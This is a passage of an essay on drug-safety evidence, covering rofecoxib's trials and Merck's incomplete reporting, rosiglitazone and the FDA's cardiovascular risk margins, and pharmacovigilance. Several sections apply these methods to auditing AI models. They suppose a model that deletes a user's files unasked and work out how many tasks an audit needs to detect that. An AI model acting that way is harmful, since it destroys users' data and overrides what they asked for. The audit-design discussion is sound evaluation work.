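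Bombardier and colleagues described this as a lower rate of heart attacks on naproxen, not a higher rate on rofecoxib. These are arithmetically the same but imply different causes. Drazen (2005), an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published VIGOR, later wrote that without a placebo group it was unclear whether rofecoxib had raised the risk, naproxen had lowered it, or the difference was due to chance.

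Patients on naproxen had fewer heart attacks than patients on rofecoxib, so the reason hardly mattered to someone choosing between the two drugs. It mattered to everyone else because, if naproxen protected the heart, rofecoxib was no worse for the heart than taking nothing, and patients at risk could add low-dose aspirin. But if rofecoxib caused heart attacks, millions of people were taking a dangerous drug for pain that other drugs could treat.

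### The case for naproxen

The idea that naproxen protects the heart had some scientific basis. Unlike rofecoxib, naproxen reduces thromboxane and keeps platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. VIGOR's planners had already noted in the study design that clots might be less common on drugs like naproxen, and they had independent committees review such events for a later pooled analysis. They had not planned a separate analysis of these events for VIGOR itself.

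VIGOR's heart attacks also fitted the theory in one respect. Merck had excluded people who were taking aspirin, but 4% of those enrolled had a history of heart disease or stroke for which the FDA recommended aspirin. That group accounted for 38% of the heart attacks. Among the remaining patients, the difference between the drugs was not statistically significant, but they had only about 13 heart attacks, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the risk.

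The other rofecoxib trials also seemed to support the explanation that naproxen protected the heart. Bresalier and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 23 trials, with more than 28,000 patients, that found no significant increase in cardiovascular risk with rofecoxib compared with placebo or NSAIDs other than naproxen. Rofecoxib's defenders could ask why, if the drug caused heart attacks, the excess appeared only in comparison with naproxen.

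On 8 February 2001, Merck argued before an FDA advisory committee that naproxen's protective effect was the only explanation. The FDA's reviewer could not dismiss the idea but doubted that it explained everything, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a drug-safety publication from Public Citizen. No study had shown that naproxen prevents heart attacks, and its effect on platelets wears off, while aspirin's is irreversible. Supporters of the explanation replied that taking naproxen twice a day maintained the effect.

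The weakest part of the argument was how much protection naproxen would have had to provide. To explain the VIGOR result on its own, it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks. When researchers in Switzerland and Britain later combined 11 observational studies, they found 14% fewer heart attacks among naproxen users, and studies funded by Merck tended to show a larger benefit. HealthDay reported that a cohort study funded by Pfizer, which sold a competing drug, found a 25% reduction in cardiovascular events.

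Still, VIGOR alone did not refute the theory. The 95% confidence interval for the naproxen rate ran from 0.1 to 0.7 times the rofecoxib rate, so a 30% reduction from naproxen, not far from the 25% in the Pfizer study, could have produced the published numbers when combined with some bad luck. Naproxen probably explained a small part of the difference, but nobody could measure that part from one trial.

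### What could have tested it

Adding a placebo group of 4,000 patients to VIGOR would probably have settled the matter in 2000. That group would have had about five heart attacks if naproxen prevented 14% of heart attacks and rofecoxib caused the rest of the difference, but about as many as the rofecoxib group if naproxen explained the whole difference. A larger trial with only the original two groups would have measured the ratio of their heart attack rates more precisely but left its cause ambiguous.

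Doctors could not reasonably leave people with rheumatoid arthritis on placebo for nine months. A third group could have taken a different NSAID, one with little lasting effect on platelets, but the test would have been less certain because that NSAID might also have harmed the heart. It was better to test rofecoxib against placebo in people who did not need a painkiller. Merck was already doing this in trials of whether the drug could slow Alzheimer's disease or prevent growths in the bowel.

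Outside researchers could only compare results across trials. Mukherjee (2001) compared the heart attack rate in VIGOR with the rate among people on placebo in four aspirin trials, and found that the rate was higher in patients on rofecoxib. But VIGOR enrolled rheumatoid arthritis patients, who are more prone to heart disease than the people in the aspirin trials, so Merck could attribute the gap to the patients.

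### APPROVe: placebo, and three years

APPROVe, the trial that ended the argument, tested whether rofecoxib prevents polyps in the large bowel. Starting in February 2000, Merck enrolled 2,586 people who had had a polyp removed. For three years, they took either a placebo or 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, half the dose used in VIGOR. In May 2000, after the VIGOR results became available, the organisers began letting participants take low-dose aspirin. An outside committee reviewed each suspected clot without knowing which treatment the participant was taking.

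Bresalier and colleagues counted 46 patients with confirmed events on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. The ratio of the two rates was 1.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11. Heart attacks made up much of the difference, with 21 on rofecoxib and 9 on placebo. Ten people died in each group. The safety board and the steering committee stopped the trial about two months before its planned end.

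APPROVe had less than a third as many patients as VIGOR and was only just large enough to detect a doubling of risk. At the placebo rate of 0.78 events per 100 patient-years, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling requires about 3,000 patient-years in each group, and APPROVe had 3,059 and 3,327. It had that chance because it followed patients for years and counted strokes, angina and other clots as well as heart attacks.

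Merck said at the withdrawal that there had been no excess risk in the first 18 months. The counts show why someone might think so:

| Period | Events on rofecoxib (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 18 months | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Second 18 months | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

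The confidence interval for the first 18 months includes a doubling of risk, so the data cannot establish that short-term use was safe. After 18 months, the difference between the groups grew by 1.13 events per 100 patient-years, mostly because the placebo rate fell by 0.75, while the rofecoxib rate rose by only 0.38. A drug that became dangerous after 18 months should mainly have raised the rate among the people who took it. The placebo rate may have fallen because healthier patients stayed in that group, or by chance.

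Other evidence points to earlier harm. In the Pfizer-funded cohort, the extra events began within 60 days. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* mentions observational studies that suggested a higher risk within the first 30 days. These findings could have other explanations, because the people who got rofecoxib may have differed from those who got something else. But the findings still make it hard to defend 18 months as a safe period.

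The 2005 analysis of APPROVe covered only events during treatment and the 14 days afterwards, but 32% of patients on rofecoxib had stopped early, compared with 25% on placebo. Investigators later followed patients for at least a year after treatment and counted 76 with clots on rofecoxib and 46 on placebo, according to MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity*. The ratio was 1.7, a little lower than before, so the main result did not depend on the 14-day limit.

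A regulator could not have used blood pressure to forecast heart attacks on rofecoxib the way the FDA used jaundice to forecast liver failure. Blood pressure did rise within four weeks on rofecoxib, by an average of 3.4 mm Hg in the upper reading, while it fell slightly on placebo. But when Bresalier and colleagues adjusted for blood pressure, the ratio for clots fell only from 1.92 to 1.87.

### Why doctors did not notice

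If a doctor has 100 patients on rofecoxib who resemble the Tennessee users, about one of them would have a heart attack each year even without the drug. If the drug doubles the risk, about two would. Both patients probably have high blood pressure or a history of smoking that could explain the heart attack, so the doctor can't tell the two cases apart and has little reason to report either.

With RotaShield, investigators could look for an excess of cases in the two weeks after a dose. People took rofecoxib every day for months or years, so their heart attacks could not cluster in a short period after a dose. The reports sent to the FDA also lacked a count of users and a comparison group. Mukherjee searched the FDA's database of these reports in October 2000, and the FDA prepared two reviews of them in February 2001. But heart attacks were so common even without the drug that a list of them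 among rofecoxib users could prove very little.

Complete medical records would have helped, but slowly. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* used British records to examine how soon the risk could have been detected, comparing current with past users. After two years on the market, the estimated ratio was 1.48, with a confidence interval of 0.95 to 2.32. After three years, the ratio was almost the same, at 1.46, but the additional cases had narrowed the interval to between 1.18 and 1.81, making the result statistically significant.

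### When the trials together showed the risk

Researchers could have combined the existing trials without waiting for APPROVe. In a cumulative pooled analysis, researchers order trials by when their results became available and recalculate the overall effect after each one. They can then see when the evidence would have become clear had someone pooled the results as they arrived.

The Swiss and British researchers did this in November 2004 with 18 of Merck's trials in arthritis and back pain. Before VIGOR, the running total showed no increase in heart attacks. Adding VIGOR lowered the p-value to 0.07, and further trials soon brought it below 0.05. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the rate on rofecoxib was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

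Recalculating a p-value after every trial makes it more likely to fall below 0.05 by luck at some point, but here it stayed below as more trials came in. The comparator is a more serious problem. Of the 64 heart attacks in the final total, 24 came from VIGOR. Rofecoxib nearly tripled the heart attack rate compared with naproxen, but the ratio compared with placebo was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12. The researchers tested whether these results differed by more than chance and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.41), but with so few events, the test would probably have missed a real difference. Rofecoxib patients in the pooled trials had more heart attacks than the others, but naproxen could still have been a large part of the reason. To rule that out, the researchers had to rely on the observational studies.

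In 2009, Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues avoided the problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. The 30 trials included 20,152 people. They counted deaths from any cause together with clots in the heart, brain and elsewhere.

| Data available by | Ratio, rofecoxib to placebo (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
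| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | below 0.001 |

On these figures, the risk became visible around mid-2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. But outsiders could not have seen it then. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reports that six of the trials came to light only through lawsuits against Merck. Those six included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

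Merck said the analysis used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions. All of its authors had worked or were working as consultants for people suing the company, which is a good reason to check their choices, including their choice of outcome. Merck's pooled analyses, in which the company's own researchers took part, covered many of the same trials but used a narrower outcome, based on heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes. They found no significant increase over placebo. Any extra deaths on rofecoxib that had nothing to do with the heart would count in Ross's measure but not in Merck's.

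*Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* argues that there was no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials before APPROVe. The risk could still have been visible in 2001, since a result can be too weak to prove harm but strong enough to act on, as CDC's early data on RotaShield were. Patients had alternatives to rofecoxib, although some would have had more stomach bleeding with those drugs. The FDA had Merck add warnings to the label in 2002 but did not require the new safety trial that outside doctors had asked for.

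### Counting the people harmed

Estimating the total harm requires multiplying three uncertain quantities: how long people took the drug, how often they would have had heart attacks without it, and how much the drug raised that rate. The Swiss and British researchers applied their ratio of 2.24 to two groups of patients. At the heart attack rate in Merck's trials, rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack for every 556 people treated for a year, compared with one for every 70 at the rate among Tennessee's Medicaid patients. Over a million patient-years, the two rates give about 1,800 and about 14,000 extra heart attacks.

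David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied NSAID users in the Kaiser Permanente health plan. In an early version of their work, which the FDA posted online in November 2004, they estimated that US patients would have avoided more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 if they had taken celecoxib, a similar drug from Pfizer, instead of rofecoxib. This comparison may understate the harm, because celecoxib itself raised the risk of serious cardiovascular events by a factor of 2.3 in a placebo-controlled trial whose results came out in early 2005.

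The figures people quote from Graham's 2005 paper are much higher, on the order of 100,000. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* gives a figure of up to 120,000 cardiovascular events, including 40,000 to 60,000 deaths. Such calculations apply a ratio measured in one group, such as trial volunteers or health plan members, to everyone who took the drug. They also depend on how many users took high doses and how many already had heart disease. The order of magnitude is plausible for a drug with so many users, but the exact numbers deserve little confidence.

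### What Merck knew and what it published

Merck paid for the trials, held the data and employed some of the authors. This would have mattered less if the published papers had been complete. In December 2005, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the VIGOR paper contained inaccurate data that cast doubt on some of its conclusions. The published rates implied about 17 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib, but the FDA's files listed 20, which made the rate five times the naproxen rate instead of four.

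Merck answered that the three missing heart attacks had occurred after the cutoff date for the analysis. A fixed cutoff is reasonable because it stops a company from choosing the most flattering day to end the count. But readers needed to know that more cases had come in, especially when the argument was about so few. The FDA had the full count, and outsiders could get it from the agency's files. *Reporting bias in medical research* cites a 2002 reanalysis that used those files and found a significant increase in serious clots. Because the FDA had all three cases, their absence from the article that doctors read does not explain why the agency was slow to act.

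*Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compared two published trials with internal documents that Merck had to hand over in court. In one trial, the death rate on rofecoxib was 2.55 times the rate on placebo (confidence interval 1.17 to 5.56). In the other, the confidence interval for this ratio was 1.26 to 15.53. Across both trials, 34 of 1,069 patients on rofecoxib died. The published articles, from 2004 and 2005, described the drug as "well tolerated" and did not analyse the deaths, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Court Documents Show Minimized Mortality Risk*.

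Merck told American Medical News (2008) that the charges were "false, misleading or lack context" and that it had provided complete mortality data from the Alzheimer's study. Even if it had, the doctors who read the two articles did not have those data. Bresalier and colleagues mention an analysis that included Alzheimer's trials and found no excess of cardiovascular events, but a company can truthfully report such a finding and still leave out that more people died. The causes of these deaths are also unclear. Rofecoxib may have killed the patients in some other way, some of the deaths may have been unidentified heart attacks, or chance may have exaggerated the difference.

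Something similar happened with ADVANTAGE, a 12-week comparison with naproxen in 5,586 patients. The published article omitted some of the deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, later said that Merck had designed, paid for and run the trial, written the first draft, and given him the cardiovascular data he used. An independent author is little protection if he sees only the data the sponsor selects. In APPROVe, by contrast, Merck held the data but the outside investigators had full access to them. Since 2007, American law has required companies to register most drug trials and submit the results to a public database.

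### What each remedy would have changed

The trials before approval could not show a doubling of heart attacks because they were too small and too short and enrolled too many healthy people. Better disclosure would not have helped then, because there was hardly anything to disclose. Recruiting people with heart disease would have helped most, because fewer patients would have been needed to detect the harm. It would also have exposed people at high risk to an unproven drug, but such people began taking it anyway as soon as it went on sale, and no one was counting their heart attacks.

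After VIGOR, the main obstacle was the comparator, naproxen. Once the early Alzheimer's data came in, around 2001, the obstacles were analysis and disclosure. Merck then had enough placebo-controlled data to see a warning sign, and a regulator or independent group with the same data could have done the analysis that Ross did eight years later. The results would have greatly weakened the argument that rofecoxib looked harmful only because it was compared with naproxen, though they would not have proved that it caused heart attacks.

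Alignment audits also face the comparator problem. An AI developer may find nothing concerning in a new model that it had not already seen in older ones, but this does not rule out faults they share. If the new model does worse, the developer still has to work out whether behaviour has deteriorated or the older model did unusually well on that test. It is hard to imagine a placebo for an audit, so developers would need to set a fixed standard of acceptable behaviour before the test.

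Pooling is harder to apply to AI audits. All 30 trials that Ross pooled tested the same drug, while AI developers often replace a model within months. Combining results from successive versions makes sense only if the versions share a fault and show it at similar rates, which a developer would have to demonstrate first. Outsiders would also need the results of tests that the developer chose not to publish. Without those results, they would be in the same position as doctors in 2001, when data from more than a third of the patients in placebo-controlled trials were not public.

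## Rosiglitazone and the rule that a stated risk must be ruled out

Rosiglitazone (Avandia), GlaxoSmithKline's pill for type 2 diabetes, came into use in 1999 and was one of the two drugs that replaced troglitazone. In 2007, a pooled analysis of its trials suggested that it raised the risk of heart attack by 43%, and experts disagreed for years about whether it did. As with rofecoxib, heart attacks were common even among people not taking the drug, and no single trial had been large enough to show an increase. In December 2008, the FDA responded by telling makers of new diabetes drugs how large an increase in cardiovascular risk they had to rule out.

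### Forty-two trials with few heart attacks

Heart disease is the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers concentrated on lowering high blood sugar because it contributes to the complications of diabetes. According to *The Timeline of the Association Between Diabetes and Cardiovascular Diseases*, cardiovascular safety was not the main question in studies of diabetes drugs before 2007.

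Nissen and Wolski (2007), in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*, analysed trials that others had run for other purposes. According to touchENDOCRINOLOGY's *The Blow Up*, they started with 116 possible studies and kept the 42 that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised control group and reported both heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. These had about 28,000 patients. The odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on rosiglitazone as in the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). For cardiovascular death, the odds ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74).

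Critics objected to how the two researchers combined the trials. The researchers' method compares the number of heart attacks on the drug in each trial with the number expected if the drug had no effect, then adds up the differences. A trial without any heart attacks adds nothing to the sum. Other methods keep such trials in, for example by adding a fraction of an event to each group. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk* reports that the excess of heart attacks was no longer statistically significant under some of these corrections, but all the pooled analyses of rosiglitazone that it discusses leaned towards harm. *Rosiglitazone*, a re-analysis of the same trials, also lists analyses by the manufacturer, the FDA and the Cochrane Collaboration as supporting the original finding. Because the lower limit of the original confidence interval was 1.03, a reasonable change of method could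 make the result lose statistical significance without changing the estimate much.

The way the trials counted events was a bigger problem. None of them was designed to study the heart. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a larger set of 54 rosiglitazone trials that went to the FDA in 2010. In 15 of them no patient had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21 only one group had any. In two thirds of the trials, control patients dropped out at a higher rate than rosiglitazone patients. If investigators stopped counting when a patient left, they would have followed the rosiglitazone patients for longer and recorded more heart attacks among them even if the drug was harmless. Nissen and Wolski could not correct for this because they lacked access to the original data showing when each event occurred.

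### What RECORD could settle

A trial called RECORD was already under way, mainly to count cardiovascular events. Its 4,447 patients were taking metformin or a sulfonylurea, the standard diabetes drugs. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half took metformin and a sulfonylurea together. The investigators had set a margin of 1.20 for the risk of hospital admission or death from cardiovascular causes on rosiglitazone, relative to the other group. After an average of five and a half years, 321 patients on rosiglitazone and 323 in the other group had such an event. The risk ratio was 0.99 with an upper confidence limit of 1.16, so rosiglitazone met the margin.

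RECORD did not settle whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of heart attack. The hazard ratio was 1.14, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.63, which includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had reported. The similar totals for the main outcome also hid the harm from heart failure, which led to hospital admission or death in 61 patients on rosiglitazone and 29 in the other group. The main outcome included these cases, but the rosiglitazone group had fewer events of other kinds, which offset them.

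RECORD's use of sulfonylureas in the comparator group was also open to question. In an older trial, patients taking the sulfonylurea tolbutamide died of cardiovascular causes about two and a half times as often as patients on diet alone. If sulfonylureas harm the heart, a drug no worse than them may harm it too. The argument over VIGOR was the reverse, that its comparator, naproxen, could have made rofecoxib look dangerous by protecting the heart.

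RECORD's final results came out in 2009 but did not keep rosiglitazone in wide use. According to *Pharmacological Utility of PPAR Modulation for Angiogenesis in Cardiovascular Disease*, an FDA advisory meeting concluded that the drug carried considerable cardiovascular risks. In 2010 the FDA restricted who could prescribe and dispense it, and it left the European market. Patients lost little because they could take pioglitazone, which had not raised the same concern.

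The FDA lifted the restrictions in November 2013. Its notice, *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013), cited data from RECORD, a large, long-term trial, that showed no increased risk of heart attack compared with metformin and a sulfonylurea. Two advisory committees had recommended easing the limits that June. The agency said its concern was "considerably reduced", according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). It later ended the remaining risk-management programme in another notice on the same medicines.

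In 2013 the FDA said the data "do not confirm" the signal, which is a weaker claim than saying they exclude it. A simple weighted average of RECORD's heart attack ratio and the ratio from the 42 trials is about 1.29, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.64, so anyone who trusts both equally still has some reason to suspect a modest harm. The FDA relied on RECORD, which is defensible because the trial was long and its investigators set out to count these events. But it had only about 120 heart attacks, too few to distinguish a harmless drug from one that raises the risk by a third.

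### A limit fixed before the trial

Nissen and Wolski had argued that their findings also raised doubts about how the FDA approved diabetes drugs. In a background paper for a later advisory meeting, the FDA (2018) listed other warnings from the same years. In pooled trials of muraglitazar, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 9 of 1,351 in the control groups, a ratio of 2.23. In the ACCORD trial, doctors lowered one group's blood sugar to a stricter target than usual, but this did not help those patients live longer, and 257 of them died compared with 203 in the other group.

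The FDA's guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) required companies to compare cardiovascular events on a new diabetes drug with those in the control groups and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the ratio. To win approval, a company had to show that the interval's upper limit was below 1.8. If the limit fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug but would generally require another trial, under powers it had gained in 2007, to show that the limit was below 1.3. If the limit was already below 1.3, the company would usually need no further trial.

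A small trial produces a wide confidence interval, which makes a non-significant result more likely but a risk margin harder to meet. The company has to collect enough data to show that a large increase in risk is unlikely.

The guidance also dealt with the weaknesses that critics had found in the rosiglitazone trials. A committee was to check each suspected event without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Companies were to enrol older patients and patients with kidney disease or advanced diabetes, and to run trials for longer than the usual three to six months, perhaps for at least two years.

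The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. A trial with about 460 events could produce that estimate with an interval from 1.25 to 1.8. The drug tested would meet the numerical limit even though the trial had shown it was harmful.

### How many events a margin takes

The precision of the ratio depends on the number of events, and on the number of patients only because more patients have more events. Suppose two groups of equal size have d events between them. The natural logarithm of the ratio then has a standard error of about 2/√d. The upper confidence limit lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate. If the drug has no effect, the estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above zero in 90% of trials. So for a 90% chance that the upper limit falls below a margin M, a company needs

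(1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√d = ln M

With z_a for 1.96 and z_b for 1.28, this rearranges to

d = 4 × (z_a + z_b)² / (ln M)²

The numerator is about 42. For a margin of 1.8, (ln M)² is 0.345, so d is about 122 events. For a margin of 1.3, (ln M)² is 0.069, so d is about 610 events. The makers of semaglutide planned for at least 122 events in SUSTAIN-6, the trial they ran before approval to exclude a ratio of 1.8.

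The table shows what each limit requires and how well it screens out a drug as harmful as rosiglitazone appeared to be in 2007. The patient-year figures are based on an assumed rate of 3.5 events per 100 patient-years, roughly the rate in SAVOR-TIMI 53, a later trial of the diabetes drug saxagliptin in high-risk patients.

| | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk margin | 1.8 | 1.3 |
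| Events needed | 122 | 610 |
| Patient-years needed | about 3,500 | about 17,000 |
| Highest estimated ratio that passes | 1.26 | 1.11 |
| Chance that a harmless drug passes | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that a drug with a true ratio of 1.43 passes | about 25% | about 0.1% |

The FDA thus let a company sell its drug after collecting a fifth of the events, and people who took the drug before the second trial ended were exposed to any risk not yet ruled out. A drug that raised the risk by 43% had about one chance in four of reaching them. If the FDA had required the 1.3 limit from the start, hardly any such drug would have reached the market, but patients would have waited longer for the good ones. Most of the FDA's advisers had favoured a limit between 1.2 and 1.4, without the looser first step.

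Even the tighter margin allows considerable harm. A million patients like those in SAVOR-TIMI 53 would have about 35,000 cardiovascular events a year, and a 30% increase would add more than 10,000. A regulator has to choose the margin by weighing the possible harm against the drug's benefits and the cost of a larger trial, because no calculation can show that this much harm is acceptable.

Drug programmes from before the guidance would have had difficulty meeting even the looser limit of 1.8. The FDA counted 40 cardiovascular events in the original trials of saxagliptin, 38 for liraglutide and 18 for alogliptin. If 40 events split evenly between two equal groups, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is 1.86, and with 18 events it is about 2.5.

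### What the trials found

By October 2018, companies had completed eight cardiovascular outcome trials under the guidance. None showed an increase in the main outcome, usually a combination of cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke. The saxagliptin trial had 1,222 events, the liraglutide trial 1,302 and the alogliptin trial 621. The trials compared each drug with placebo, added to usual care, so patients on placebo could take other diabetes drugs.

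In SAVOR-TIMI 53, though, more patients on saxagliptin than on placebo went to hospital with heart failure. Heart failure was not part of the main outcome, so the drug still satisfied the FDA's margin. The increase might have been due to chance, as can happen when investigators examine many outcomes. But the trial of alogliptin, a drug of the same class, showed an increase of similar size, though it was not statistically significant. That trial was shorter, and the FDA could not tell whether longer follow-up would have confirmed the harm. Trials of another drug, canagliflozin, showed a higher risk of amputation, which was also outside the main outcome.

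Other trials showed an unexpected benefit. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, patients on empagliflozin had fewer major cardiovascular events than patients on placebo, mainly because fewer died of cardiovascular causes. Heart attacks did not fall markedly, and there was weak evidence of more strokes. Liraglutide also reduced major cardiovascular events. The FDA later approved both drugs for reducing cardiovascular death in people with type 2 diabetes, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Companies had run these trials to rule out a harm, but the trials were also large enough to show benefits that the smaller approval trials would probably have missed.

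### The case for ending the requirement

These trials took many patients and years. SAVOR-TIMI 53 alone enrolled 16,492 people and followed them for a median of 2.1 years, or about 35,000 patient-years. The FDA applied the rule to every new diabetes drug, even when earlier trials had shown no sign of danger. In 2018, after eight trials without an excess, the agency's advisers urged it to base post-approval requirements on warning signs in each drug's own trials. Citeline's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that committee members thought longer pre-approval trials in a wider range of patients could replace the separate outcome trials.

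Eight clean trials are limited evidence that future diabetes drugs will be safe. If those eight drugs were a random sample of future diabetes drugs, as many as 31% of future drugs could be harmful, at 95% confidence. The eight came from only three drug classes, so they are not eight independent observations. The rule may also have led companies to abandon risky drugs early, which would partly explain the clean record. On the other hand, companies now have a commercial reason to run outcome trials, because a proven benefit to the heart helps sell a drug.

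In March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft sets no risk margin that every drug must rule out. It recommends at least 4,000 patient-years on the drug in phase 3, with 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. At least 600 patients should have cardiovascular disease, 600 should be over 65 and 500 should have moderate or severe kidney disease. Companies need a minimum number of events only when there is a specific concern.

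These numbers far exceed the 100 patients treated for a year in ICH's E1 guideline, but they give less assurance about heart risk than the old rule did. If 1% of patients have a major cardiovascular event each year and the control group is as large as the drug group, the trials would have about 80 events. If the drug doesn't change the risk of these events, the trials would have about a 75% chance of excluding a ratio of 1.8 and a 22% chance of excluding 1.3.

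In May 2026 the FDA still labelled the replacement a draft, "not for implementation". Its *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026), which lists the new and revised drafts planned for the year, includes no revision of it.

The old margin of 1.8 is still in use. When the FDA approved Eli Lilly's pill orforglipron, it asked for more evidence on the heart and liver, according to pharmaphorum's *Lilly says Foundayo safety confirmed in ACHIEVE-4 trial*. ACHIEVE-4 compared the pill with insulin glargine, and its investigators chose the 1.8 margin in advance, ConsultantLive reports. HealthDay's *EASD* (2026) gives event rates of 4.2% on orforglipron and 5.0% on insulin among 2,749 patients, which implies about 126 events, close to the formula's 122. The ratio was 0.84 with an upper limit of 1.20, so the result would have met the stricter margin too.

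Companies can now also choose a comparator whose effect on the heart is known, unlike naproxen's in VIGOR. Eli Lilly tested tirzepatide against dulaglutide, which already had a proven cardiovascular benefit. The company's *FDA approves Lilly's Mounjaro (tirzepatide) to reduce cardiovascular risk in adults* (2026) gives a ratio of 0.92, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01.

### What an AI audit would need

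An AI developer could make the same kind of claim about a new model. It would first have to define a harm precisely enough that graders could agree on each case without knowing which model they were judging. "Deletes files that the user did not ask it to delete" might be precise enough, whereas "concerning behaviour" is too vague. The developer would then give an older model the same tasks for comparison, and fix the margin before seeing any results.

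It would also need enough events. If both models wrongly delete files in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, excluding a ratio of 1.3 takes about 610 deletions, or 610,000 independent tasks between the two models. Excluding 1.8 takes 122,000 tasks. The developer could use fewer tasks by choosing ones that provoke the fault more often, as drug companies did by enrolling sicker patients. At 1 deletion in 20 tasks, 12,200 tasks would be enough to exclude 1.3, but the developer would have to show that the ratio between the models is the same in ordinary use. If neither model wrongly deletes a file, there is no ratio to estimate, and the developer can only use the rule of three to put an upper limit on each model's deletion rate.

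The comparator should also stay the same from one release to the next. With 610 events, a model that truly causes the harm 10% more often than its predecessor has about an even chance of meeting the 1.3 margin. After ten such releases, each compared only with the one before it, the harm would be 2.6 times as common as at the start, even though every model had passed.

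## What surveillance after approval finds and misses

A company can rule out a stated increase in risk only if someone thought of that risk before the trial. To find harms that no one anticipated, regulators depend on pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines already in use. Its oldest tool is the spontaneous report, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the regulator about a suspected harm outside any study. The regulator's staff search these reports for signals, which are patterns that suggest a new harm and need checking.

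### Thalidomide and the Yellow Card

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Women in 46 countries took it during pregnancy, many for morning sickness, though nobody had tested it in pregnant women. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities, often with shortened or missing limbs. In December 1961 *The Lancet* printed a short letter from an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, who had seen an unusual number of severe birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken the drug. He had followed up observations made by a midwife, Pat Sparrow.

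These defects were so unusual that a few cases in one practice stood out. But it took four years for anyone to publish the connection, and Britain had no national system for collecting such observations. In 1963 the government asked Derrick Dunlop, a physician, to set up a committee on the safety of drugs, and the Yellow Card scheme followed in 1964. Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the country that year. The *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* reprints his letter.

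Reporting to Britain's Yellow Card scheme is voluntary for doctors and patients, and requires only a suspicion. *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, lists Dunlop's principles as speed, confidentiality and a commitment to report suspicions. By November 2014 the scheme had received more than 750,000 reports. It was receiving about 25,000 a year, 7% of them directly from patients, who had been able to report since 2005.

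### From one patient to a boxed warning

The FDA approved fezolinetant (Veozah), a pill for hot flashes during menopause, in May 2023. One patient had normal liver tests before she started the drug. Within 40 days she had fatigue, nausea, itchy skin and yellow eyes. Her ALT, the liver enzyme from the troglitazone trials, was more than ten times the normal level, and her bilirubin was more than three times. Her prescriber ran an ultrasound scan and tests for viral hepatitis and found no other cause. After she stopped taking it, her symptoms went away and her blood tests slowly returned to normal. According to the Indian Health Service's *Rare occurrence of serious liver injury with use of fezolinetant*, the case reached the FDA through MedWatch, the agency's channel for reports from doctors and patients.

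The FDA (2024) concluded that the drug had injured her liver. On 12 September 2024 it added a warning to the label and recommended monthly blood tests for the first three months of treatment. In December it upgraded the warning to a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

Severe liver injury has such a low background rate that one report was enough once the prescriber had ruled out other causes. The label already warned about raised liver tests, which gave FDA staff another reason to take the report seriously. Applying Hy's law strictly would have excluded this patient, because her level of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that can indicate a blocked bile duct, was more than four times normal.

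The case did not show how common the injury is. Pharmacies dispensed the drug to about 28,700 Americans in May 2024, but dividing one report by that number would not give a rate, because others had taken the drug in earlier months and the FDA could not know how many injuries had gone unreported.

The report went into the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), which had replaced an older database in 2012. On 11 March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace FAERS and its other reporting databases. Before that, the FDA handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, for products from vaccines to pet food. AEMS changes how people can search the reports, but Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that companies' reporting duties remain the same.

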